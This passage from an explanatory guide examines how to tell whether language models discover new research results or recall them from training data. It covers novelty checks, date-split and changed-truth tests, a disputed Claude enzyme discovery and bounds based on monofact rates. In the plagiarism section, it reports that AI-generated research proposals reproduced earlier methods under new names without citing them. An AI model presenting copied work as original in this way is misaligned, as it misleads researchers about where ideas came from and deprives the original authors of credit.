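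They blame the program's reliance on matching keywords. That could explain why it missed a technique with several names, but the papers on e-fold cross-validation use exactly that term and were available on Semantic Scholar. The AI Scientist's manuscript on the idea didn't cite them. Either the model never searched for the term, or its search returned the papers and it didn't count them as a match, so a better search engine might not have helped.

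The test covered only 12 ideas in one narrow field, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate. In earlier trials, the program had labelled some ideas as not novel. Some of the 12 may also have been the first to apply an established technique to recommender systems, which could reasonably count as novel.

Sakana has since produced a second version, which *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes as a tree search rather than the fixed sequence of four stages used in the first. The results from the first version, which used a model from 2024, don't show how well the second judges novelty.

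### Experts who looked for the source

In 2024 Si and colleagues found that experts rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than proposals written by people. Those experts weren't looking for copied work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 50 machine-written documents to 13 experts and told them to assume plagiarism and search for the source. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents for this study using Si's program, four were example proposals published by Si's team, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist.

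The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Seven documents had a confirmed score of 5 and five had a confirmed 4, so 24% of the documents contained what Gupta and Pruthi consider plagiarism. The figure is 36% with the cases in which they couldn't reach the authors.

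One of Si's published examples proposed "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how unsure a language model is. Its steps matched those of a 2023 paper but had new names, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper agreed that the method was theirs.

The experts didn't examine any human-written proposals, so it's unclear how much copying they would have found in those under the same instructions. Telling people to assume plagiarism may also lead them to see it where there is none. The earlier papers' authors lowered four of the scores by at least two points, although the 24% figure already includes these changes. The experts also had limited time, so they could have missed some sources.

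The study also doesn't establish where the copied methods came from. Si's program retrieves papers on the topic and shows them to Claude before it writes anything. Claude might have taken a method from those papers, remembered it from training, or arrived at it independently. An expert who finds the earlier paper can tell that the idea is old, but not whether the model trained on that paper.

### How automated checks missed the copies

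Si's program had already checked these proposals for originality. Claude searched Semantic Scholar until it had 100 papers or had run 10 rounds, picked the 10 most relevant, and compared each with the proposal. This step discarded only about 1% of proposals, yet four of the 36 new proposals, or 11%, had a confirmed score of 5. If that rate is typical, the check removes one proposal in 100 and lets about 11 direct copies through, so it catches at most one copy in 12. This estimate is rough because the sample is small.

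To test detectors on a larger scale, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as research proposals. They asked two models to detect the copying under three conditions. The table shows the percentage of copies each model detected.

| Model | From memory alone | With a Semantic Scholar search | With the original paper supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.3 | 51.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 68.5 | 89.0 |

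The models usually recognised a copy when they had the original in front of them, so the main difficulty was finding it. With a search, the chance of catching a copy is

$$P(\text{caught})=P(\text{source found})\times P(\text{copy recognised}\mid\text{source found})$$

Claude's searches found the right paper about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%, assuming the models recognised a paper they found as reliably as one the researchers supplied.

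The results from memory are the most relevant to someone who asks a chatbot that has no search tool whether an idea is new. Claude missed nearly every copy. GPT-4o did better, probably because it had written the disguised proposals itself, as Gupta and Pruthi suggest. It may also have been more inclined to call any proposal a copy. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often either model would wrongly call an original proposal a copy.

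Two specialised tools did worse than the chatbots. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it received, unsurprisingly, since it matches text. OpenScholar, a research assistant that searches 45 million papers, also caught none, even though it compares embeddings and should be better at finding reworded text. For the documents with a confirmed score of 4 or 5, it listed the true source among its suggested papers only once.

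These detection rates determine how much a failed search should reassure the water-use researcher. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that somebody has already published her design. If her search would catch 51% of earlier versions and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to

$$\frac{0.25\times0.49}{0.25\times0.49+0.75}\approx0.14$$

If the search would find only one in 12 earlier versions, the chance is still about 23%. Both models in this test date from 2024. Newer ones that can run longer searches and read full papers should do better. She could estimate the rate for her own chatbot by describing a few published experiments in unfamiliar words and counting how many it finds.

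### Agreement with human reviewers

Even when a search returns the right papers, the model has to decide whether the idea differs from them in important ways. In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements with those of human reviewers for 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference on language technology. They gave each model the sentences from a paper's introduction that describe what is new, and asked it for positive, neutral and negative comments on the paper's novelty.

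One of their measures, coverage, is the share of the reviewers' points that closely resemble something the model wrote. Another, which they call correctness, compares the mix of positive, neutral and negative comments:

$$1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i|p_i-t_i|$$

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's comments that are of type i, and tᵢ is the reviewers' share. If 60% of the reviewers' comments are positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative, and the model's are 80%, 20% and 0%, the score is 0.8. The name is misleading, because a model could score a perfect 1 by making different comments in the same proportions.

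The table shows both measures with and without retrieval, which gave the models extra material from outside the paper. SEA-E is a model fine-tuned on peer reviews.

| Model | Coverage, no retrieval | Coverage, retrieval | Mix of comments, no retrieval | Mix of comments, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
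| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SEA-E | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

No model covered more than 27% of the reviewers' points. It's hard to say how bad this is, since two human reviewers often raise different points too. Retrieval lowered coverage for nine of the 11 general-purpose models. Wu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved material misled the models and distracted them from what was new in the paper.

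Another possibility is that retrieval helps in a way the benchmark can't measure. If a model finds an earlier paper that the reviewers missed, its objection won't match any of theirs and may count against it. Testing whether retrieval helps would require papers with known predecessors, like Gupta and Pruthi's disguised proposals. The reviews in NovBench are also mainly of accepted papers, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether models can recognise an unoriginal one.

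### A disputed discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a huge DNA database and picked out 20 promising candidates. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Claude searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions before passing the candidate to Anthropic's scientists.

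The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that the new part was the row of repeats and an additional protein. Anthropic didn't claim to have discovered the enzyme. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. Mestre had come across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised filed a patent covering them and others in 2023. His group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude for years to write code and draft manuscripts.

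Mestre says he gave Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the systems. His group had also identified the repeats more than a year earlier, using data from a 2022 experiment, and had shared that analysis with Claude. Anthropic's agents used the same experimental data. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what he shared, and he doubted that the agents could otherwise have found such rare systems so quickly.

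Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system. It also said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures from Mestre that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. They support his account of what he shared, but don't show that any of it reached the agents.

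Mestre later told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his group's work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He now thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic didn't respond to CNN's request for comment. Its scientists had given the agents five example enzymes, but The Irish Times notes that they had not described their exact prompts.

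### Why neither search need find unpublished work

Claude's literature search may well have given the right answer, since both sides' accounts are consistent with nobody having published a description of the repeats. But some specialists already knew about the systems. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that he had been discussing them with Mestre for years. A search of published papers can't find conversations between colleagues or drafts in a private chat. A patent search might have found the enzymes, since patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months. But the 2023 filing wouldn't describe the repeats if Mestre's group noticed them only after submitting it.

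A search of the training corpus could also find nothing. Pasting a draft into a chatbot doesn't change the model's weights, and the company may store the conversation without adding it to a training corpus. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, someone could search all of Claude's training data and not find what Mestre typed. If a developer trains on conversations, it might use them only in later training, and a search of the web text would miss them.

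Even if a search of the complete training data found nothing, the information could have reached the agents another way. Anthropic's scientists could have heard about the systems from other researchers and chosen their examples accordingly, even without realising it. There is no evidence that they did. Independent discovery is also possible. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

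The full prompts and logs would help show how much guidance the agents had. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his analysis of the repeats. If that model found the repeats from the same starting instructions, his conversations weren't necessary for the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be worse at the task.

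## New experimental designs and answers beyond the training data

Rerunning a search with an older model is one way to tell whether a model discovered a result or remembered it, and the same idea works for predictions. A model that correctly predicts an experiment's result may have worked it out or may have trained on the paper that reports it. People who can't search the training data can still choose or write questions where the model couldn't have memorized the paper, where memorization is easy to check, or where the memorized answer would be wrong.

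### Experiments published after the cutoff

A date split compares a model's accuracy on results from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used one in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* to check whether GPT models could predict experiments on people in everyday settings. They started with 6,544 papers in leading economics journals and kept 276 that report a field experiment. Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's setting, treatments, participants, outcomes and conclusions. For each conclusion, it also wrote one version with the direction reversed and another that denied any relationship. If the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. A GPT model read the setting and picked one of the three conclusions.

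Guessing would get a third of the 1,261 conclusions right. Over 20 attempts at each, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when the prompt asked it to think about the deciding factors first, and 75% without that step.

This version of GPT-4o had a cutoff of October 2023. If its success came from remembering papers, it should have done worse on papers from 2024, but it did better on them than on papers from any other year. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just remembering the journal articles.

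The evidence is weaker than it looks, because economists usually circulate working papers long before a journal publishes them. A 2024 article could have been on the web in 2022 with the same conclusions. A stricter split would use the date on which the results first became public. The sample is also small, with 276 papers over 25 years, or about 11 a year. If 2024 contributed 11 papers, and accuracy varied between papers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an assumed figure), the average for 2024 would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, which is large enough to hide a moderate drop in accuracy.

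Guessing is also a weak baseline. Journals favour experiments that find an effect, so the version that denied any relationship was probably seldom right, and common sense is often enough to predict the direction of the effect. A model that had learned only what economists tend to find could do well on papers outside its training data.

Asking the same question repeatedly wouldn't have exposed many of the mistakes. The model was nearly always right on 71% of conclusions and nearly always wrong on 18%. If it usually repeated the same wrong answer, an answer it gave consistently had about an 80% chance of being right, hardly better than the overall 78%.

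The water-use researcher's messages rely on social norms, which Chen and colleagues list among the subjects that make prediction difficult. The regression behind that claim gives her little reason to worry. For GPT-4o with the extra reasoning step, the topics and their positive or negative tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, which could easily be chance (p = 0.32). A bigger problem for her is that the test covered only the direction of an effect, so the 78% doesn't show whether a model can tell a 3% fall in consumption from a 1% fall.

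### Asking for a result without the data

A recall audit measures how much of a paper's content a model can reproduce when given its title or description. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) needed one because they had asked models to reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies. All the studies predated the models' training cutoffs, so a model could have reached the right answer by remembering it.

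They measured effects with Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. In the audit, Claude Opus 4.7 got each paper's reference and main claim, but no data. It was asked whether it knew the paper, what the paper found, and what the test statistic and sample size were, and was told not to guess.

Claude claimed to know 14 of the 180 papers, and none of the effect sizes it recalled came within 0.20 of the original. That margin is generous, since researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 a small effect. In the main experiment, where Claude had the data and the paper to work from, it produced estimates for 169 studies, and half of them came that close. So it's unlikely that Claude got those results by recalling the effect sizes.

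The audit also shows why a model's claim to know a paper needs checking, like its other statements about its training. But 14 papers is a small sample, and Holtdirk and colleagues don't report how many of the 14 claims came with a number. Even if all of them did, zero successes in 14 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 19%. The model may also have recognised more papers than its answers indicated. A stricter audit would require the model to give a number for every paper, then compare the errors with those on papers it couldn't have seen.

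Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that exposure could help in less obvious ways. A model that can't recall an effect size might still choose a better analysis because it trained on the paper. Another of their results is consistent with this. Claude's estimates fell within 0.05 of the original for 24% of studies when it had the full paper, 24% when they removed the methods section, and 22% when it had only the abstract. They suggest that the model works mainly from the claim and the structure of the dataset, but it might instead have already known the methods. An audit of remembered effect sizes can't separate these explanations.

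Researchers can also use a recall audit to estimate where a model's knowledge of a literature ends, much as *LLMLagBench* does for news events. Suppose a model averages 90 out of 100 when describing papers from one month and 50 for papers from the next. The drop is more informative than either score, because a title can give away much of a paper. A model could score well on "Text messages about neighbours cut household water use" after seeing only the title. A sharp drop suggests that most of the later papers weren't in the training data, but any one of them could have been online early, which is a reason to check papers individually. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) screened papers by title for memorisation before using them to test whether models could come up with recent research ideas.

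### A laboratory where the answer has changed

Both methods depend on estimating what a model has seen. A changed-truth test avoids this by altering the facts so that a memory of the original study leads to the wrong answer.

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The model under test gets the notebooks, data and interim conclusions that a laboratory had at one point in its work. It designs experiments in ordinary language and sends them to a second model that simulates the laboratory. The second model looks up the recorded result or, if the laboratory never tried those conditions, runs a program fitted to the laboratory's data. The model under test has a limited budget for experiments and finally submits a report, which a third model scores against what the laboratory later found.

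Many of these records are public, so a model could have trained on them. Wan and Zhu therefore made 11 altered versions that changed the hidden facts but kept the task text identical. The model's conclusion matched the new facts in eight versions. In another, it got only the direction right. In one, its conclusion was consistent with the new facts, but the model hadn't verified it. In the remaining version, the model never tested the part that had changed.

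This is stronger evidence against recall than a date split because it works even if the model trained on the original study. The text is identical in both versions, so differences in wording or difficulty can't explain why the conclusion changed.

However, Wan and Zhu took the new facts from documented cases of the same kind of problem. Suppose the original fault was a contaminated solution and the new one is an inaccurate pipette. Both are common causes of bad readings, so a model that identifies the pipette has used its measurements to choose between familiar explanations. That is useful, but the model hasn't had to think of a new explanation.

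Wan and Zhu also ran two simpler checks. In the first, the models had no tools or data. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the conclusion for none of the 52 tasks and worked out the answer for two, while Claude Fable 5.2 recalled one. In the second, they set the experiment budget to zero, and neither Opus 5.5 nor a DeepSeek model passed any task. The second result is less informative about memory, because part of the score depends on evidence the model collected during the run, so a model could remember the right conclusion and still fail.

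The best model, Fable 5.2, averaged only 45.0 out of 100. On tasks that needed experiments, the most common reason Opus 5.5 scored zero was that it accepted an explanation without testing it. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which was delivering only about 70% of the sample. A problem that is new to a model can still resemble old ones closely enough to suggest the wrong explanation.

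### Altering the experiment

Marcel Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, their 2025 model of human behaviour, on altered versions of the experiments it was trained on. They made Centaur by fine-tuning a Llama model on written records of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants. It predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and what the participant has done so far.

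Centaur, a fine-tuned version of Llama, predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in three tests. One changed only the cover story of a decision task, from spaceships to magic carpets. Another offered three options instead of two. The third used logical reasoning, which was absent from the fine-tuning data. Llama's original training data could still have included descriptions of similar experiments, so these tests are better evidence of what fine-tuning added than of whether the experiments were new to the model.

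To test whether Centaur used the instructions, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced them with an instruction to choose the same option every time. A model that followed the new instruction should have predicted that option throughout, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than conventional models of cognition did. It was probably relying on patterns in the earlier choices, such as people's tendency to repeat an option that has just paid off. Critics led by Jeffrey Bowers also pointed out that Centaur could repeat back far longer strings of digits than people can. Predicting people well in familiar experiments therefore doesn't guarantee humanlike behaviour in new ones.

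A test of prediction could change the description of an experiment in two ways. Researchers could reword it without changing the experiment, in which case the model's prediction should stay the same. They could also change only a detail that affects the result, and then the prediction should change. A model that has learned only what usually happens in this kind of experiment could pass the first test but fail the second.

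### Familiar designs in unseen papers

Splitting papers by date can ensure that a test paper wasn't in the training data, but nearly everything in that paper may still resemble earlier work. Suppose 80% of earlier studies found that people use less water or energy after seeing how their use compares with their neighbours'. If new studies resemble the earlier ones, a model that always predicts a decrease would be right about 80% of the time on them too.

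For the water-use researcher, a correct prediction that consumption will fall is weak evidence that the model understood her design. A prediction that the effect will disappear within two days depends on the new part of her design. Comparing the model with a rule that always predicts the average earlier result would show whether the model is more accurate.

Wen, Ma and Liang's method offers a way to measure how far a design is from what a model would propose by itself. One model, the generator, tries to arrive at the main idea of a paper it hasn't been given. It asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to every possible answer. A second model, which knows the idea, picks an answer each time. If the generator had given the chosen answer a probability p, the cost is −log₂ p bits, so surprising answers cost more. A third model judges whether the final idea matches, and this step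 can add to the cost too. With a total cost of K bits, the generator's chance of reaching the idea without help is

$$P(\text{reaches the idea unaided})\ge\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right]$$

where the average is over repeated guided runs. In an illustrative example, the generator gives "computer vision" a probability of 0.30 when it asks about the field, so that answer costs 1.74 bits. Three answers cost 7.38 bits altogether, and the chance of reaching the idea unaided is at least about 1 in 170.

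Wen and colleagues tested this on 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, needing a median of 69.9 bits to produce a paper's idea, which implies at least about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of producing it unaided. The real chance could be much higher, and a better set of questions would raise this lower bound. The method also separates an idea from its wording. GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102.4 bits for an idea and 1,147.1 bits for the exact text of its summary.

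A low score for the water-use design would suggest that it is close to what a model would generate anyway, even if nobody has published it. It could also mean that the model trained on the same proposal, which is why the papers needed a memorisation check. Nobody has yet shown that models predict results more accurately for designs with low scores. The questions also started from a map of deep-learning topics, so a researcher in another field would have to build a new map.

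### Estimating what a training set left out

All these tests examine a model's answers. A different approach starts from the training data and estimates how much lies just outside it. It uses the Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose an ecologist records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species she has recorded only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next bird has a 20% chance of belonging to a species she hasn't recorded. If she removed one bird at random from her records, the chance that its species appeared nowhere else in them would be 200 in 1,000. The next bird is in much the same position as the one she removed.

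For a training set of N documents that each state one fact, a monofact is a fact that occurs exactly once, and the monofact rate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\text{number of facts that occur exactly once}}{N}$$

If a training set has one million documents and 200,000 facts that each appear only once, the rate is 0.2. Another document drawn from the same source would have about a 20% chance of stating a fact missing from the training set.

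Kalai and Vempala used this in 2024 to prove a lower bound on how often a model writes false statements. It is related to the bound on birthday errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In the form given by Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, the bound is

$$f(\text{false})\ge\hat\mu-\text{CE}-\frac{3e^{-m}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{N}}$$

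Here f(false) is the probability that the model writes a false statement when it generates text without a prompt. CE is the model's calibration error, which measures how far the probabilities it assigns are from the true frequencies. The number m reflects how heavily false statements outnumber true ones, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The proof assumes that the documents contain only true statements and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

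For the million documents, suppose calibration is perfect, m is large and δ is 0.05. The last term is about 0.005, so at least 19.5% of what the model writes should be false. A calibrated model must give some probability to facts missing from its training data, because they make up about 20% of the world it models. When it writes something new, it can't distinguish the true statements from a far larger number of false ones.

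### A ceiling on discoveries

On those assumptions, a model would almost never write a true statement that was missing from its training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic for science, where existing knowledge makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. A chemist who has studied many compounds of iron and oxygen can propose a new one that is more likely to be real than a random combination of elements.

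They therefore divide unseen statements into two groups. Statements on the frontier have a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. The rest are arbitrary, and nearly all are false. A discovery is a true statement on the frontier. It has to be new to the model, but people may have known it for years.

Some of the frontier statements a model writes will be false. The expected ratio of discoveries to false frontier statements lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model should produce, on average, one false statement for every discovery. Limiting the model to safer statements would reduce these errors but make its discoveries less surprising.

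The total is also limited by how much the training data left out:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{discoveries})\right]\le\beta\left(\hat\mu+\text{CE}+\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

For the million documents, take β = 0.5 and no calibration error, and keep δ at 0.05. The last term is about 0.0035, so the ceiling is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.0035), or about 0.10. At most about a tenth of what the model writes should be discoveries. (The proof also requires that the groups used to check calibration never mix frontier statements with statements from the training set.)

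A ceiling doesn't guarantee any discoveries. For that, Uzunoglu and colleagues prove a floor, using ρ for the share of the model's unseen output that is arbitrary:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{discoveries})\right]\ge\alpha(1-\rho)\left(\hat\mu-\text{CE}-\frac{3e^{-m}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

If α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the floor for the same corpus is about 0.01. The model's rate of discovery could then be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The ends of this range depend on α and β, which the researchers admit are hard to estimate. Calibration error widens the range by raising the ceiling and lowering the floor.

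### New materials and DNA edits

To test whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1.

In the materials task, a model had to give a material's exact formula from a list of chemical elements, some target properties and the geometry of a crystal with the identities of its atoms removed. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The researchers counted an example as a monofact if no other training example used the same set of elements. They trained the model first on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 with written reasoning.

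The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Monofact rate | With crystal geometry | Without crystal geometry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 1.0 | 27.8% | 20.6% |

With the geometry, the gain from the lowest rate to the highest is 6.5 percentage points (standard error 1.1), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain comes in the upper half of the range. The difference between rates of 0 and 0.5 is only 1.2 points, about the size of its standard error.

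The DNA task was to find a single edit to a sequence of 200 bases that would produce given changes in activity in three types of human cell. In one example, activity had to fall by 0.39 on a logarithmic scale in one cell type and barely change in the other two. The right answer was to replace G with C at position 100. A sequence of this length has 600 possible single-base replacements, so 16 different random guesses would succeed less than 3% of the time, even if they were limited to replacements.

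Here a monofact was a sequence that shared no more than 150 bases with any other training example. The first stage of training used 20,000 examples and the second used 4,000. After each stage, both models recovered a larger share of the edits as the monofact rate rose, whether they had one attempt or 16. The activity measurements came out in October 2024, after both models' cutoffs, but the original sequences are from the public human reference genome, so only the measurements were new.

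These experiments test the predicted trend, not the size of the bounds. With a rate of zero and perfect calibration, the ceiling would be almost zero, yet gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas. This is consistent with the theorem because the model had 16 attempts and a detailed prompt, and it had learned chemistry before the fine-tuning. The experiment also counts sets of elements, while the theorem counts statements, so the experiment's rate can be zero even if every formula in the training set appears only once.

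A higher monofact rate might increase discoveries simply by giving the model more variety to learn from. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the rate from 0 to 0.4 while keeping each training set at 10,000 examples drawn from 5,000 sets of elements. Discoveries still increased with the rate. But when both totals are fixed, raising the rate also changes how the other examples are distributed. At a rate of 0, each set of elements has two examples, while at 0.4 there are 4,000 sets with one example each and 1,000 with six. Seeing six compounds of the same elements might teach a model how formulas vary, so the monofacts may not explain the whole increase.

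Another result fits the theory better. When the researchers repeated the second-stage training data three or five times, calibration error grew with the monofact rate, but discoveries no longer did. The monofact rate was the same as before, so the rate alone doesn't determine how much a model discovers.

For held-out materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and false statements both increased, consistent with the predicted link between them. For the 2025 materials, 98% to 99% of the formulas the model gave were absent from its training set at every monofact rate, and a higher rate made more of them correct. Any formula that didn't match the recorded one counted as false, so a different material with the right properties would also count as false.

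### One rate for a whole training set

A monofact rate describes a whole training set, so it can't be used to classify a single query. The rate of 0.2 for the million documents would be the same whether none of them or half of them mentioned water, and whether the water-use design lay on the frontier or was an arbitrary combination of words. To place one prediction on the frontier, the researcher would still have to estimate how likely it was to be true given everything in the corpus, which was the original problem.

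The rate also depends on what counts as one fact. In theory, paraphrases of the same statement count as one fact. In the experiments, one fact was a set of elements or a group of similar DNA sequences. For a corpus of web pages, someone would need to extract the claims from every document and match the paraphrases before counting. It isn't obvious what would count as one fact in a collection of field experiments. The specific claim "messages cut water use by 3%" may occur once, while the general claim "comparison with neighbours reduces consumption" occurs thousands of times.

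Even a monofact rate limited to one subject may not transfer to another. Uzunoglu and colleagues added DNA examples to the materials training and found that the model tended to discover more materials as the monofact rate of the DNA data rose, though unevenly. A model fine-tuned on the DNA examples alone found far fewer materials, and the DNA rate made no difference.

### Tests for the water-use forecast

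The researcher can't learn much about her forecast from a corpus-wide rate, but she could adapt the other tests to the model she plans to use.

| Test | What she could do | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Date split | Ask for the results of similar experiments that first became public after the cutoff | Whether the model predicts unseen studies better than a rule that always predicts the average earlier result |
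| Recall audit | Ask for the effect sizes in well-known studies of neighbour comparisons, then check the papers | Whether the model has accurate results to extrapolate from |
| Claimed against actual recall | Ask which studies it knows, and include some that she has made up | Whether its claims to know a study are worth anything |
| Changed truth | Give it invented data in which the messages increase water use | Whether its conclusions follow the data or the usual finding |
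| Altered experiment | Reword the design, then separately replace the random days with every Monday | Whether the prediction depends on the design or on the wording |

The date split would probably be the most useful, but she may struggle to find enough recent experiments. If the model got the direction of the effect right in 24 of 30, its accuracy would be 80%, with a standard error of about 7 points. That wouldn't be enough to show that it was better than a rule that was right 75% of the time. She would learn more by scoring the predicted size of each effect, because the direction is too easy to get right.

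She could run the altered experiment in an afternoon. She should ask the model to predict consumption on the day of a message and on each of the next three days. If it gives the same numbers whatever the schedule, it probably isn't using the new part of her design. If the numbers change in a sensible way, the forecast is worth taking more seriously, though it could still be wrong.

No earlier result can test the forecast for the random schedule itself. She could write down the model's prediction and then run a small pilot with, say, 50 households. A pilot that small couldn't reliably measure a 3% fall, but it could test cruder predictions, such as whether people still open the messages after the first two weeks.
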